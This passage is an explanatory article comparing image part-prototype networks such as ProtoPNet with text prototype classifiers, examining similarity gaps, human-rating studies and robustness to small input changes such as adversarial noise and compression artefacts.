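# Do critiques of image part-prototype networks apply to text prototype classifiers?

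## How image and text prototype classifiers make and explain a decision

A prototype classifier is a machine-learning model that labels an input by measuring how close it is to a set of learned reference points, called prototypes. A bird classifier might label a photograph "clay-colored sparrow" because part of the photograph resembles part of a sparrow in its training data. A restaurant-review classifier might label a new complaint "negative" because the complaint resembles one in its training data. The explanation for the user has the same form as the computation, since it lists the training examples that the input was close to and how much each one counted toward the label.

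Most methods for explaining neural networks fit an explanation to a network after it has been trained. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) instead proposed building a comparison with prototypes into the network, so that the explanation consists of quantities used in the decision. Later researchers based most of the critiques discussed here on its image classifier, ProtoPNet (short for prototypical part network). Text classifiers keep some parts of ProtoPNet, change others and omit a few, and whether a critique of the image version applies to them depends a good deal on which parts those are.

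Image and text prototype classifiers both use an encoder, a neural network that turns an image or a text into vectors (lists of numbers). Developers usually pretrain the encoder on other data. A prototype is also a vector, which the classifier learns in training and then compares with every input. People can't read a vector, so the user sees a displayed example instead, either a patch of a training image or a training text. Latent similarity is how close two vectors are, which designers measure by distance or by the cosine of the angle between them.

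### ProtoPNet

Chen and colleagues trained their main model to distinguish 200 bird species. The encoder is a standard convolutional network, which processes an image region by region, with two small layers added on top. It starts from filters pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each holding one vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. These 49 patch vectors keep the image's spatial arrangement, so the vector in the top left cell corresponds to the top left of the photograph.

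Each prototype has the same length as one patch vector, so the network can compare it with every cell of the grid. This makes it a part prototype: it stands for a region of an image, such as a head or a wing. Chen and colleagues gave each class ten prototypes, which comes to 2,000 for the 200 species. For prototype $p_j$ the network computes the squared distance to each of the 49 patch vectors $z$, converts the distances into similarity scores and keeps the highest score:

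$$g_j = \max_{z}\ \log\frac{\|z-p_j\|^2+1}{\|z-p_j\|^2+\epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that keeps the score finite when a patch vector and a prototype coincide. As the distance grows, the fraction approaches 1 and the score approaches zero. In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype for the head of its own species and 1.447 against a prototype for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. If we ignore $\epsilon$, those scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. At a squared distance of 1 the score is only 0.69, although vectors of this length can lie much further apart. Scores therefore vary widely among close matches, while all poor matches score near zero.

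Because the network uses only the prototype's highest score across all positions, a sparrow's head can produce the same score anywhere in the frame. The other 48 scores do not affect the decision, but the network keeps them as a map of where the prototype matched well or badly.

The final layer turns the similarity scores into a decision. For every pair of a prototype and a class it holds a class weight, the number by which it multiplies that prototype's similarity for that class. Adding up the products gives each class a total, called its logit:

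$$\text{logit}_c = \sum_j w_{cj}\, g_j$$

The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities, and the model predicts the class with the largest logit. The layer has no constant term, so only the prototypes contribute to the decision.

Training has three stages, which the developer may repeat. The first stage trains the encoder and the prototypes together while the class weights stay fixed, at 1 between a prototype and its own class and at −0.5 between a prototype and every other class. The training objective combines the usual penalty for wrong answers with a cluster cost, which falls when each training image has some patch near a prototype of its own class, and a separation cost, which falls when the image's patches stay away from the prototypes of other classes. The fixed weights also encourage this separation. If a patch of a woodpecker image lies too close to a gull prototype,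 the woodpecker logit drops, and training can correct this only by moving the patch and prototype vectors, since the weights can't change at this stage.

The second stage is projection. After the first stage, a prototype may be any point in the latent space, and there may be no image that corresponds to it. Projection replaces the prototype vector with the encoding of the nearest patch from a training image of the same class. The classifier then compares new inputs with the encoding of a real image patch, which is why Chen and colleagues claim that a user can see the prototype.

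Moving a prototype vector can change the model's predictions, so the paper gives a theorem about when a correct prediction will stay the same. The theorem assumes, among other things, that projection moves the prototypes only a little relative to their distances from the image's patches. A correct prediction then survives if its logit exceeds the runner-up's by a certain margin, which is at least 13.9 with ten prototypes per class. This bound is conservative, so a prediction with a smaller lead may also survive.

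The last stage adjusts the class weights while keeping the encoder and prototypes fixed, which improves accuracy further. A penalty pushes the negative weights towards zero because Chen and colleagues wanted few explanations of the form "this is a woodpecker because it does not look like a gull". On cropped bird photographs, the models scored at most 3.5 percentage points below the same encoders without a prototype layer, and the two models built on VGG encoders (an older family of image networks) scored slightly above their counterparts.

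To show the user a prototype, the software runs its source photograph through the trained network, enlarges the 7 by 7 map of similarity scores to the size of the photograph, and cuts out the smallest rectangle that encloses the top 5% of values. For a new image, it also enlarges the similarity map, then overlays it on the photograph as a heatmap and draws a box around the area that matched best. For a test image of a red-bellied woodpecker, the explanation pairs the bird's head with the head in a training photograph, at a similarity of 6.499, and its wing with a wing from the training data, at 4.392. The weighted scores add up to the logit for that species.

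*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of the models that followed ProtoPNet, gives three reasons why researchers regard the design as inherently interpretable: the decision layer is a simple linear model, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The model's arithmetic guarantees the first two, but the architecture alone cannot guarantee the third, which is a claim about how vectors relate to what people see in pictures.

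### The usual design for text

A text reaches the classifier as a sequence of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the encoder's vocabulary. In the usual design the encoder condenses the whole sequence into a single vector $e$. The classifier compares $e$ with each of $m$ prototypes, multiplies the similarities by class weights and adds up the products:

$$\text{logit}_c = \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_{cj}\,\text{sim}(e, p_j)$$

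This is the same final layer as ProtoPNet's, but each text is encoded as a single vector instead of a grid of vectors, so there is no maximum to take and no map of positions to turn into a heatmap. Each prototype is a whole-sentence prototype, meaning that the model compares it with the vector for an entire text, which may be a review of several sentences. To explain a decision, the software displays the training text whose encoding is nearest to each influential prototype.

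Before ProtoPNet, a network by Li and colleagues compared whole images. Chen and colleagues describe it as the closest work to their own. Each of its prototypes stood for a complete image, and a decoder, a second network that turns vectors back into pictures, drew the prototype for the user. The decoder failed to produce realistic pictures when trained on natural images, which is one reason ProtoPNet shows pieces of training photographs instead. The text models follow the earlier network in comparing whole inputs and, for the most part, follow ProtoPNet in showing training data.

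*Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming and Qu, 2019) applied the idea to sequences with a model called ProSeNet. Its encoder is a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a vector that summarizes what it has read so far. The vector after the last item represents the whole sequence. The similarity between a sequence and a prototype is $\exp(-d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between their vectors, so it is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as the distance grows. The class weights cannot be negative, so a prototype can support a class but never count against one directly.

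Later models replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, that others had already pretrained on large amounts of text. *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models* (Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues, 2021) presents two versions of Proto-Trex, one with whole-sentence prototypes and one that works on groups of words. *PROTOTEX* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) applies its model to news sentences, which it sorts by whether they contain propaganda. Only one of its 20 prototypes covers the class without propaganda, on the reasoning that such sentences are distinguished mostly by what they lack. In *Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023), an attention layer gives each token a weight, and the weighted sum of the token vectors becomes the vector for the text. *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification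 Through Prototype Learning* (Wei and Zhu, 2024) introduces ProtoLens, which departs from the usual design by comparing its prototypes with spans of the text.

| Model | Unit compared with a prototype | Encoder | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProSeNet (2019) | Whole sequence | Recurrent network | Yes, onto a training sequence or, optionally, part of one |
| Proto-Trex (2021) | Whole sentence, or groups of words in the second version | Pretrained transformer | Yes for sentences, no for groups of words |
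| ProtoTEx (2022) | Whole sentence | BART or BERT | No |
| proto-lm (2023) | Whole text, after weighting its tokens | BERT, RoBERTa or BART | No; each prototype receives a training text as its label |
| ProtoLens (2024) | Span of a text | BERT or similar | No; prototypes move towards an average of three training sentences |

(BERT, RoBERTa and BART are pretrained transformers that their developers released between 2018 and 2019.)

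Papers use the word "projection", which the last column refers to, in different ways. ProSeNet, like ProtoPNet, uses it to mean replacing each prototype with the nearest training encoding, which ProSeNet does every four passes through the training data. Xie and colleagues use it to mean finding the nearest training text and attaching it to the prototype as a description. Here it always means replacing the vector. If a model skips that step, the displayed text is only a neighbour of the prototype. How much that matters is discussed later.

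The similarity measure differs too. Friedrich and colleagues tried both distance and cosine, and they consider cosine more robust because it ignores vector length. Das and colleagues feed normalised distances into the final layer without converting them into similarities. A negative class weight in their model therefore makes closeness to a prototype count in favour of a class, and anyone who reads the weights as they would ProtoPNet's would get the evidence backwards.

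Whole-sentence prototypes are still used. In *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, Wei, Fazli and Zhu use them in a surrogate, a separate, simpler classifier trained to agree with a large language model so that the surrogate's explanations can be used to explain the larger model.

### A decision worked through

Ming and Qu show a short explanation from a review classifier that predicts "negative" for the input "pizza is good but service is extremely slow". The explanation includes two examples. "Good food but worst service" has a similarity of 0.69 and a weight of 2.1 for "negative", while "service is really slow" has a similarity of 0.30 and a weight of 1.1. Multiplying similarity by weight gives contributions to the "negative" logit of about 1.45 and 0.33. A person may well think the second example better matches the complaint about slowness, but the first contributes more than four times as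 much.

A made-up case with prototypes on both sides shows more of what can happen. Suppose that a classifier of film reviews has three prototypes, each with a weight for one class only. Prototype A has a similarity of 0.9 to the input and a weight of 0.5 for "positive". Prototype B has a similarity of 0.6 and a weight of 2.0 for "positive", and prototype C has a similarity of 0.7 and a weight of 1.5 for "negative". The logits are

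$$\text{positive} = 0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 2.0 = 0.45 + 1.20 = 1.65$$

$$\text{negative} = 0.7 \times 1.5 = 1.05$$

and the model outputs "positive", with a probability of about 65% after softmax.

The prototypes rank A, C, B by similarity but B, C, A by contribution. An interface that displays only the nearest prototype shows the user A, yet removing A would not change the outcome, because B alone gives "positive" 1.20 against 1.05. Removing B, the least similar prototype, would lower "positive" to 0.45 and make it lose. A complete explanation has to report the class weights along with the similarities, and even then the user must multiply each similarity by its weight to see which example mattered.

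Such a model is transparent in that anyone can reproduce its output exactly from the similarities and the weights. But the calculation takes the similarity of 0.9 to prototype A as given. It doesn't explain why the encoder put this review so close to A, or show whether a reader would find the review similar to A's displayed example.

### Three critiques and what separates text from images

Research on the image models has produced three main critiques. The similarity critique, made in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021), is that two image parts can be close in latent space but look different to people, or look alike but be far apart in latent space. The manipulation critique is that someone can shift or weaken a match by changing the image very slightly, or can even build a working bird classifier on prototypes taken from pictures of cars, as in *Birds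 look like cars* (2025). The usefulness critique, raised in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), is that people gain little from the explanations they receive.

All three grew out of models that match patches of pixels. Text models differ from those models in the unit they compare, the kind of input they take and the history of their encoders. Each difference affects some of the critiques' premises but not others.

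Text prototype classifiers usually compare whole sentences. With an image part prototype, one can ask whether the boxed area and the displayed patch show the same thing, such as two heads. In a text classifier, a single vector represents the praise, criticism, topic and style of a sentence like "The visuals were stunning, but the plot was too predictable", an example from Wei and Zhu. A high similarity to a training review doesn't show which of these the two sentences share. However, a model that compares whole sentences doesn't box part of the input, so it avoids the error of boxing the wrong part.

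Text input consists of discrete tokens, so the smallest possible change is a different character or word. A reader can notice such a change, though it does not always alter the meaning. Someone trying to disturb an image classifier, by contrast, can alter thousands of pixels by amounts too small to see. Discreteness also makes prototypes harder to display, because an arbitrary point in the latent space does not decode into a sentence. Friedrich and colleagues give this as their reason for using the nearest training text instead.

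The encoder in a text prototype classifier is usually a pretrained language model. ProtoPNet's encoder is pretrained too, but ImageNet training teaches a network to name the object in a photograph, whereas BERT learned to fill in missing words from their context and BART to restore damaged passages. Language pretraining could make closeness between sentences a better measure of meaning, depending on what happens after pretraining. This possible advantage doesn't extend to ProSeNet, which uses a recurrent encoder. Das and colleagues keep updating the encoder while they train the classifier, so the task can move sentences closer together or further apart for reasons other than meaning. The training objective that Friedrich and colleagues write down adjusts only the prototypes and the class weights, which would leave the language model's distances between sentences unchanged.

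## Similarity to the model and similarity to a person

An explanation that pairs an input with a training example works only if the reader can see how the two are similar. A similarity gap occurs when similarity in the model's latent space disagrees with the similarity a person would judge. The example can then mislead the reader about why the model made its decision.

### A condition with two directions

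Hoffmann and colleagues say that for ProtoPNet to be interpretable, it must score two image patches as similar if and only if the patches look similar to a human.

The argument starts from a definition of interpretability. An interpretable system describes its decisions accurately, simply enough for a person to follow, and in terms that mean something to that person. ProtoPNet's descriptions are pairs of patches. Two people can explain themselves to each other by pointing at similar things only because they find things similar for the same reasons. If the network's basis for similarity were different, the user would have to work it out from the latent vectors, which nobody can read. So the pairs explain a decision only if the network's basis for similarity matches the person's.

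The equivalence is necessary for this argument but not sufficient. Shared reasons would lead a network and a person to the same verdict on every pair, but so could different reasons. If every red-headed bird in a dataset also had a short beak, a network that compared beaks would give the same verdicts as a person who compared colours, and the person would still misunderstand the network. The equivalence is also a yes-or-no condition on scores that vary continuously, so anyone who tests it has to decide how high a score counts as "similar".

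Readers rely on the two halves of the equivalence for different purposes. One half is that if the network scores two things as a strong match, a person should find them alike. Readers depend on this when they look at a single explanation. If it fails, they see a match that makes no sense or, worse, invent a reason for it.

The other half is that if a person finds two things alike, the network should give them a high score. A reader relies on this when she uses an explanation to predict other decisions. If she sees a complaint about slow service match a prototype, she expects the next complaint about slow service to match it too. Failures of this kind are harder to notice because the explanation lists only the matches that occurred, not the missing ones that a person would have expected.

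Hoffmann and colleagues made both halves of the condition fail in ProtoPNet, one with crafted noise and the other with JPEG compression (see the next section). They also accept that ProtoPNets usually reach decisions people can understand. How often the condition holds for ordinary inputs is a separate question, and answering it requires asking people.

### How people rate image matches

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran human studies of four explanation methods, recruiting 50 participants per study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Two of the methods, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, use prototypes. ProtoTree is a decision tree in which each step checks whether a certain prototype is present in the photograph. The participants rated how similar each prototype was to the image region the model had matched with it.

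For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the model's scores was 0.06, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. ProtoPNet's scores can't be compared across images, so Kim and colleagues used a rank correlation instead, which was −0.25 (p = 0.49) in one task and −0.52 (p = 0.12) in the other. As the paper words it, a negative correlation here means that people and the model agree, so both results lean towards agreement, but neither is statistically significant.

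The ProtoPNet result rests on very little data. Its two p-values are what ten data points would give, and ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each bird species. With ten points, a rank correlation must be roughly 0.65 or larger in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level, so a study like this would miss a moderate amount of agreement more often than not. Kim and colleagues interpret the absence of a significant correlation as a gap, but a fairer reading is that they found a gap for ProtoTree and could not tell whether there was one for ProtoPNet.

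*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* also criticises this design because people disagree about what the points on a fine-grained rating scale mean, and because the rectangles that mark a match often include more of the image than the area that produced the score. In the paper's own experiment, outlines marked exactly the highly activated area, and annotators had a simpler task. For each comparison, an annotator saw two matches from different models and chose the one in which the prototype and the region it had matched were conceptually closer, or answered "Both" or "None". The annotators judged 1,984 comparisons, on photographs of birds, cars, cats and dogs. In a separate experiment, annotators judged whether the prototypes made sense by themselves.

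| Model | Prototypes that people found acceptable | Matches that people found similar |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% |

(The models other than ProtoPNet are later part-prototype designs.)

People accepted less than half of each model's matches. They found nearly all of TesNet's and ProtoTree's prototypes sensible but rejected most of the matches made with them, so a sensible prototype does not ensure an acceptable match. The experiment used the prototypes that mattered most to each decision, which ought to have favoured the models. But an annotator who found both matches acceptable might still have picked only the better one, so the true acceptance rates could be somewhat higher.

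The paper offers a reason for the low rates that isn't specific to images. A prototype classifier is trained to tell classes apart, so an input only has to be closer to a prototype of the right class than to the prototypes of the wrong ones, and doesn't have to resemble any of them much. TesNet reached about 88% accuracy on seven kinds of cats and dogs with a single prototype per class, even though its prototypes bore very little resemblance to the regions they matched. The same reasoning applies to a two-label classifier of film reviews. A positive review only has to be closer to a positive prototype than to a negative one, and approval may be the only thing the review and the positive prototype have in common.

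### Why "reads alike" is less determinate than "looks alike"

The annotators in that study had a workable idea of what they were judging. They were told, for example, that a cat's face and a cat's paws should not count as similar. For pictures of animals and cars, people can decide many cases by checking whether the two outlined areas show the same part.

Sentences offer no such shortcut. Consider three invented film reviews:

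- "The courtroom scenes are gripping and the dialogue is sharp."
- "A gorgeous documentary about whales that I'd happily watch again."
- "The courtroom scenes drag and the dialogue is wooden."

The praise for the courtroom film shares a verdict with the praise for the whale documentary, but it shares a topic, a sentence structure and several words with the complaint about courtroom scenes. Someone deciding what to watch would probably pair the two favourable reviews, while someone filing reviews by subject would pair the two about courtrooms. A person told only to pick the two similar reviews could defend either answer.

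Images have this problem too, since two patches can agree in colour and differ in shape. But a small patch of a bird has only a few features to compare, whereas even a short sentence has a subject, an opinion, a tone and a structure, which can vary independently. The problem is worse for longer texts. *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory* (Hong, Baek and Wang, 2020) describes a ten-sentence restaurant review that mentions a long wait, praises the food, complains about a rude waiter and concludes that the meal wasn't worth the money. Its nearest prototype may be another review with several opinions. Ming and Qu had tested ProSeNet only on reviews of fewer than 25 words.

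So for text, half of the equivalence is neither true nor false until someone specifies how two texts should be alike. This makes a similarity gap harder to prove, because a match that surprises a reader comparing topics may make sense to one comparing verdicts. It also makes a gap easier to overlook. In *This Reads Like That*, Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2023) show a film review that complains of an "unnecessary and clumsy last scene". The most important prototype for that review calls a different film "plodding, poorly written, murky and weakly acted". Most readers would accept the match because both reviews are hostile, though the prototype doesn't mention endings. If the match shows only that both reviews are hostile, the reader has learned little beyond the predicted label.

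Text classifiers can match an input to a prototype that shares neither its topic nor its sentiment. In one example from Hong and colleagues, a ProSeNet model was given a complaint from a customer whose car had more problems after an $800 repair. The nearest prototype, with a similarity of 0.73, praises a 24-hour shop for its customer service and well-stocked shelves. Hong and colleagues chose the example because the model had labelled the complaint positive, so it shows that such matches occur but not how common they are.

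### Asking people to find the model's prototype

Two studies of text models have tested whether people pick the same prototype as the model. Both gave people a text and a few prototypes, including the model's closest match.

Ming and Qu used a ProSeNet model that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative, with 80 prototypes in effective use. Each question showed a review, its nearest prototype, two other prototypes chosen at random, and a "None of the above" option. Because "similar" is ambiguous, they asked participants to choose the sentence with the most similar sentiment. Each of the 70 questions received about 12 usable answers. The questions had no independent answer key, so Ming and Qu counted the option with the most votes as correct.

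By that standard, the model chose correctly 61.8% of the time and the average participant 66.7%. The researchers then reviewed the questions the model got wrong, replaced 13 prototypes, deleted 5, and retrained the model without loss of accuracy. In a second round, the model scored 68.2% and the participants 69.8%.

Even with sentiment specified as the respect, and with only three sentences to choose from, a participant agreed with the majority just two times out of three. That figure is on the high side, because the majority included the participant's own vote and because Ming and Qu discarded respondents who agreed with it less than half the time. A model can't be expected to match "the human judgment" of similarity more closely than people match each other, and ProSeNet came within about five points of the participants' score on this test. However, the scores leave out questions where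 "None of the above" won the vote, meaning that people thought the model's match and every alternative were poor.

The improvement after the edits is uncertain. The score rose by 6.4 percentage points, but with 70 questions per round, the standard error of the difference between the two model scores is about 8 points. Ming and Qu also deleted prototypes when the reviews near them had inconsistent sentiment, so the rise, if real, may partly reflect prototypes that represent one label more clearly.

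### How far the label alone would get

A more serious difficulty is that the other options were random. A participant who noticed only whether each sentence was positive or negative could often find the model's prototype by elimination. Suppose that half the prototypes are positive, and that the model's choice has the same sentiment as the review, as it usually will in a model with 95.5% accuracy. A quarter of the time, both random options have the opposite sentiment, and the label identifies the model's choice outright. Half the time one of them shares the sentiment, which leaves a coin toss, and in the remaining quarter all three sentences agree and the participant has to guess among them. The expected rate of agreement with the model is

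$$\tfrac{1}{4}\times 1+\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{4}\times\tfrac{1}{3}\approx 0.58$$

or 58%. The reported 61.8% is less than one standard error above that. The agreement among participants doesn't settle the matter either. If twelve people answered each question in this way, and guessed whenever the label left more than one option, each would side with the majority about 68% of the time, close to the 66.7% that Ming and Qu observed.

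This calculation doesn't show that people chose by label, and the balance of positive and negative prototypes may have been different. In the sample question that Ming and Qu print, all three options are favourable, so choosing among them takes a finer sense of similarity than the label provides. The target praises a restaurant's food and service and recommends the mushrooms with the steak. One option praises the food, entertainment and service and recommends the sangria, another praises the food and the owner, and a third is about chocolate and pistachio flavours. But the overall score combines questions like this with others that a person could answer from the label, and the published result doesn't report them separately.

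Hong and colleagues ran the other study, on their own model, ProtoryNet. It splits a text into sentences, matches each sentence with its single nearest prototype, and passes the sequence of similarities to a recurrent network that makes the prediction. A prototype therefore only has to resemble one sentence at a time. The survey had 111 participants, 42 of whom described themselves as non-technical. They answered ten questions about ProtoryNet and ten about ProSeNet. Each question again had four options: the model's prototype, two random ones and "None of the above". Participants agreed with ProtoryNet's choice significantly more often than with ProSeNet's. This held for both technical and non-technical participants, with no significant difference between the groups. Participants also found ProtoryNet's questions easier to answer.

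Random options cause the same problem here. One ProtoryNet model for restaurant reviews has 15 prototypes, six with sentiment scores on the positive side and nine on the negative. With a set like that, a person who chose only by label would agree with the model 68% of the time on positive sentences and 53% on negative ones. The survey used other prototypes, so these numbers are only a rough guide to how much the label could contribute.

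Even so, the label can't easily explain why people did better with ProtoryNet than with ProSeNet, since it was available for both. Length is a likelier reason, because a single sentence such as "food was terrible" usually expresses one opinion, and a reader can easily see whether another sentence expresses it too. This suggests that some of the trouble with whole-text matching comes from putting so much text in one vector, and that comparing smaller units would reduce it.

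Smaller units lose context. When ProtoryNet processes the complaint about the $800 car repair, it matches the last sentence, "Unbelievable!", with the prototype "but eh", which it scores as mildly positive (0.68). On its own, "Unbelievable!" could be praise or outrage, and a reader can tell which only from the sentences before it.

A stricter version of either study would draw the other options from the same class as the model's prototype. People guessing by label would then agree with the model a third of the time, and higher agreement would be evidence that people and the model share a finer measure of similarity than the class label. The study could also include pairs that people find similar but the model scores low. These would test whether similarity to a person implies similarity to the model, which a study built around the model's own best matches can barely test.

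### Changing what counts as similar

Fanconi and colleagues tested how well the distances inside a pretrained language encoder serve a classifier without adjustment. They kept pretrained sentence encoders fixed and put a prototype layer on top, so that nothing in the training could change the vectors for the texts. Then they compared an ordinary similarity measure with one in which the model learns how much each dimension of the vectors counts. For cosine similarity between a text vector $u$ and a prototype $v$, the weighted version is

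$$\text{sim}(w,u,v)=\frac{\sum_i w_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i w_i v_i^2}}$$

The weights $w_i$ can't be negative, and if they are all equal the formula reduces to ordinary cosine.

The invented film reviews show what the weights can do. Imagine that sentence vectors had only two dimensions, one for topic and one for verdict. The praise for the courtroom film is (1, 1), the praise for the whale documentary is (−1, 1), and the complaint about the courtroom scenes is (1, −1). Under ordinary cosine, the courtroom praise has a similarity of 0 to both of the others, so the measure can't say which is closer. Give topic a weight of 0.2 and verdict a weight of 1, and its similarity to the whale review rises to 0.67 while its similarity to the courtroom complaint falls to −0.67. Swapping the two weights reverses the result. The sentences and their vectors are the same throughout.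 (In a real encoder a property like verdict is spread over many dimensions, so the weights can't isolate it this neatly.)

Fanconi and colleagues tried four encoders with two similarity measures, cosine and Euclidean distance, on two tasks. The tasks were telling positive from negative film reviews and sorting news items from the AG News dataset by topic. The learned weights improved accuracy in 13 of the 16 combinations. The results for cosine, the better measure on both tasks, were as follows.

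| Encoder | Film reviews, ordinary → weighted | AG News, ordinary → weighted |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.46% → 82.14% | 78.67% → 86.13% |
| GPT-2 | 73.41% → 75.44% | 85.77% → 87.25% |
| MPNet | 81.09% → 79.55% | 86.49% → 88.09% |
| RoBERTa | 75.58% → 77.51% | 86.24% → 87.45% |

Most of the gains are between one and two points, and with Euclidean distance several are smaller than their standard errors. For MPNet on film reviews, the weights reduced performance. The large gain is for BERT on AG News, where the weights raised performance to the level the other encoders had reached without them. The encoder was fixed, so BERT's vectors must already have contained the information about topic, but ordinary cosine similarity had let other properties of the sentences outweigh it.

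Fanconi and colleagues give the same explanation in general terms: a pretrained sentence vector holds information useful for many tasks, and a classifier needs only some of it. Closeness between raw sentence vectors therefore combines several kinds of similarity, weighted without regard to the task. In a sentiment classifier that uses the vectors unchanged, a complaint about a courtroom film may lie close to a prototype partly because both texts are about courtrooms. A reader who assumes that the texts matched because they express the same sentiment would then be mistaken about the model, even though the texts are similar both to her and by the model's measure.

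Fanconi and colleagues measured accuracy and the faithfulness of highlighted words but did not ask people to judge the matches, so their results don't show whether learned weights narrow the similarity gap. That probably depends on how people compare texts. Weights that favour verdict should make the matches more sensible to readers who compare reviews by verdict, but less sensible to those who compare them by overall meaning, because the classifier will rate two reviews of the same scene as very different if one is favourable and the other isn't. In the extreme case, similarity amounts to having the same label. The explanation is then that a review is negative because it resembles another negative review, which accurately describes the model but is of almost no use to the reader.

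Human ratings of sentence similarity can't fill this gap in the evidence by themselves. Developers of general-purpose sentence encoders compare their models with people's ratings of how close two sentences are in meaning, but those ratings cover overall meaning, and the comparison applies to the encoder as released. The ratings may be a fair guide to a classifier like Proto-Trex, which uses the encoder's distances unchanged. They are a much weaker guide to ProtoTEx, whose training keeps changing the encoder, or to a model with learned weights. For those, someone would have to collect ratings of the matches that the trained classifier makes.

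## Whether small changes to the input break the match

A match that looks sensible can still depend on something in the input that a person can't see. Hoffmann and colleagues tested ProtoPNet for this in two experiments on bird photographs. Each experiment broke half of the condition that the network and a person should agree about similarity.

### Moving a match from head to stomach

Hoffmann and colleagues trained three ProtoPNets, each with a different encoder, on the bird dataset that Chen and colleagues had used. They took a photograph that a network classified correctly and a prototype that matched it well, such as a head prototype that matched the bird's head. Then they computed noise that would lower the prototype's similarity to the area it matched and raise its similarity to another area they chose. The noise could change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, too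 little for a person to notice. In one example, the noise made the head prototype match the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the head had received before.

The main text gives examples of this without a success rate, but an appendix reports one for two of the networks. The researchers took 200 correctly classified photographs and tried to move each of the five best-matching prototypes. They counted a success if at least one of the five ended up matching another area better than its original one, which happened for 99.5% of the photographs with one network and 93.0% with the other. A shift to a neighbouring area would also count, so these rates don't measure how often a match landed somewhere absurd.

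In the main experiment, every noisy image kept its correct label. This is possible because ProtoPNet uses only each prototype's highest similarity score across the image. If the noise lowers the score at the head but creates an equally high one at the stomach, the prototype contributes the same amount to the species' logit. But when the researchers designed noise of the same strength to change the labels, the two networks' accuracy fell from 75.8% and 79.6% to zero.

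Hoffmann and colleagues tried the standard defence, adversarial training, which trains the network on images containing harmful noise. It reduced the attack success rates from 99.5% and 93.0% to 34.0% and 27.0%. But accuracy on clean photographs fell by about 20 percentage points, to 56.3% and 58.8%. They used a fast version for ten passes through the data, and a more careful version might reduce accuracy less.

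### Compression as a hidden cue

In the second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 species at random, heavily compressed all the photographs of those species as JPEGs, and trained new networks on these and the unaltered photographs of the other species. JPEG compression makes image files smaller and leaves artefacts that people barely notice. Compression could differ by species in a real dataset without any attacker, if the photographs of different species came from different sources.

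They then took compressed test photographs that a network classified correctly, found the best-matching prototype for each, and measured that prototype's similarity to the uncompressed original. In the examples they show, the similarity was much lower for the original, although the two versions look alike. The ranking of the prototypes also changed, so different prototypes generally mattered most for each version.

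The three networks had learned to use compression artefacts to narrow down the species. They scored between 80% and 82% when the test photographs were compressed in the same pattern as the training photographs, but between 45% and 50% when the test photographs were uncompressed. The two test sets differ for only half the species. If each species has about the same number of test photographs, accuracy on the affected species must have fallen by twice the overall difference, or 63 to 72 percentage points. The explanation still paired one bird part with another, so a user would have assumed that the match was about plumage or shape.

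This problem was easier to fix than the noise. The researchers compressed training photographs at random, regardless of species, so that compression no longer indicated the species. The similarities became much steadier, though not completely so, and accuracy on uncompressed photographs stayed within two points of that of the ordinary networks. However, a developer can only use this fix if they already suspect which irrelevant property the network has picked up.

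### What carries over to text

The noise experiment depends on four premises: the change is too small to see, the input is continuous, the match has a location, and the encoder is fragile, meaning that a small change in the input can move its vectors a long way. The compression experiment needs only an inconspicuous change, an encoder that responds to it, and training data in which the change correlates with the label.

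A careful reader can usually spot even a one-character edit to a text, unless it swaps in a look-alike character. The Cyrillic "а" looks the same as the Latin "a", so a person sees the same word while the encoder receives different tokens. Synonyms and paraphrases are visible, but they raise a similar problem because a reader would expect the classifier to match "the film is dull" and "the movie is boring" with the same prototypes for the same reasons.

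Most edits to text are perceptible, so a test of small changes has to use edits that preserve meaning, which is harder to establish. People can disagree about whether "dull" and "boring" mean the same thing, whereas a photograph with faint noise clearly shows the same bird. Adding a single word, such as "not", can also reverse a sentence's meaning, and then the match should change. *Sentence Smith* (2025) tests whether encoders can detect changes in meaning by generating sentences that keep the wording of a paraphrase as far as possible but change its meaning. A prototype classifier can fail by changing its match when the meaning stays the same, or by keeping its match when the meaning changes.

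Discrete input makes it harder to search for a damaging change, since a program can't change a word slightly in a useful direction. It can still try many replacements and keep the ones that work. Discreteness also gives text classifiers a protection that image classifiers lack. Some tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, first convert all letters to lower case. "GREAT FILM" and "great film" then reach the encoder as the same input, so no similarity changes. *When Claims Evolve* (2025), a study of how encoders cope with edited versions of false claims, found that capitalisation had little or no effect on encoders whose tokenizers ignore case.

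The premise about location fails for whole-sentence prototypes because they match the entire input, so a match cannot move from one part to another, such as from the head to the stomach. A small change to the input can still change which prototype matches best. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) showed this in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* by attacking the earlier network by Li and colleagues, which compares whole images. They used a version with 15 prototypes of handwritten digits and looked for noise that would move an image away from the prototypes of its own digit without changing the label.

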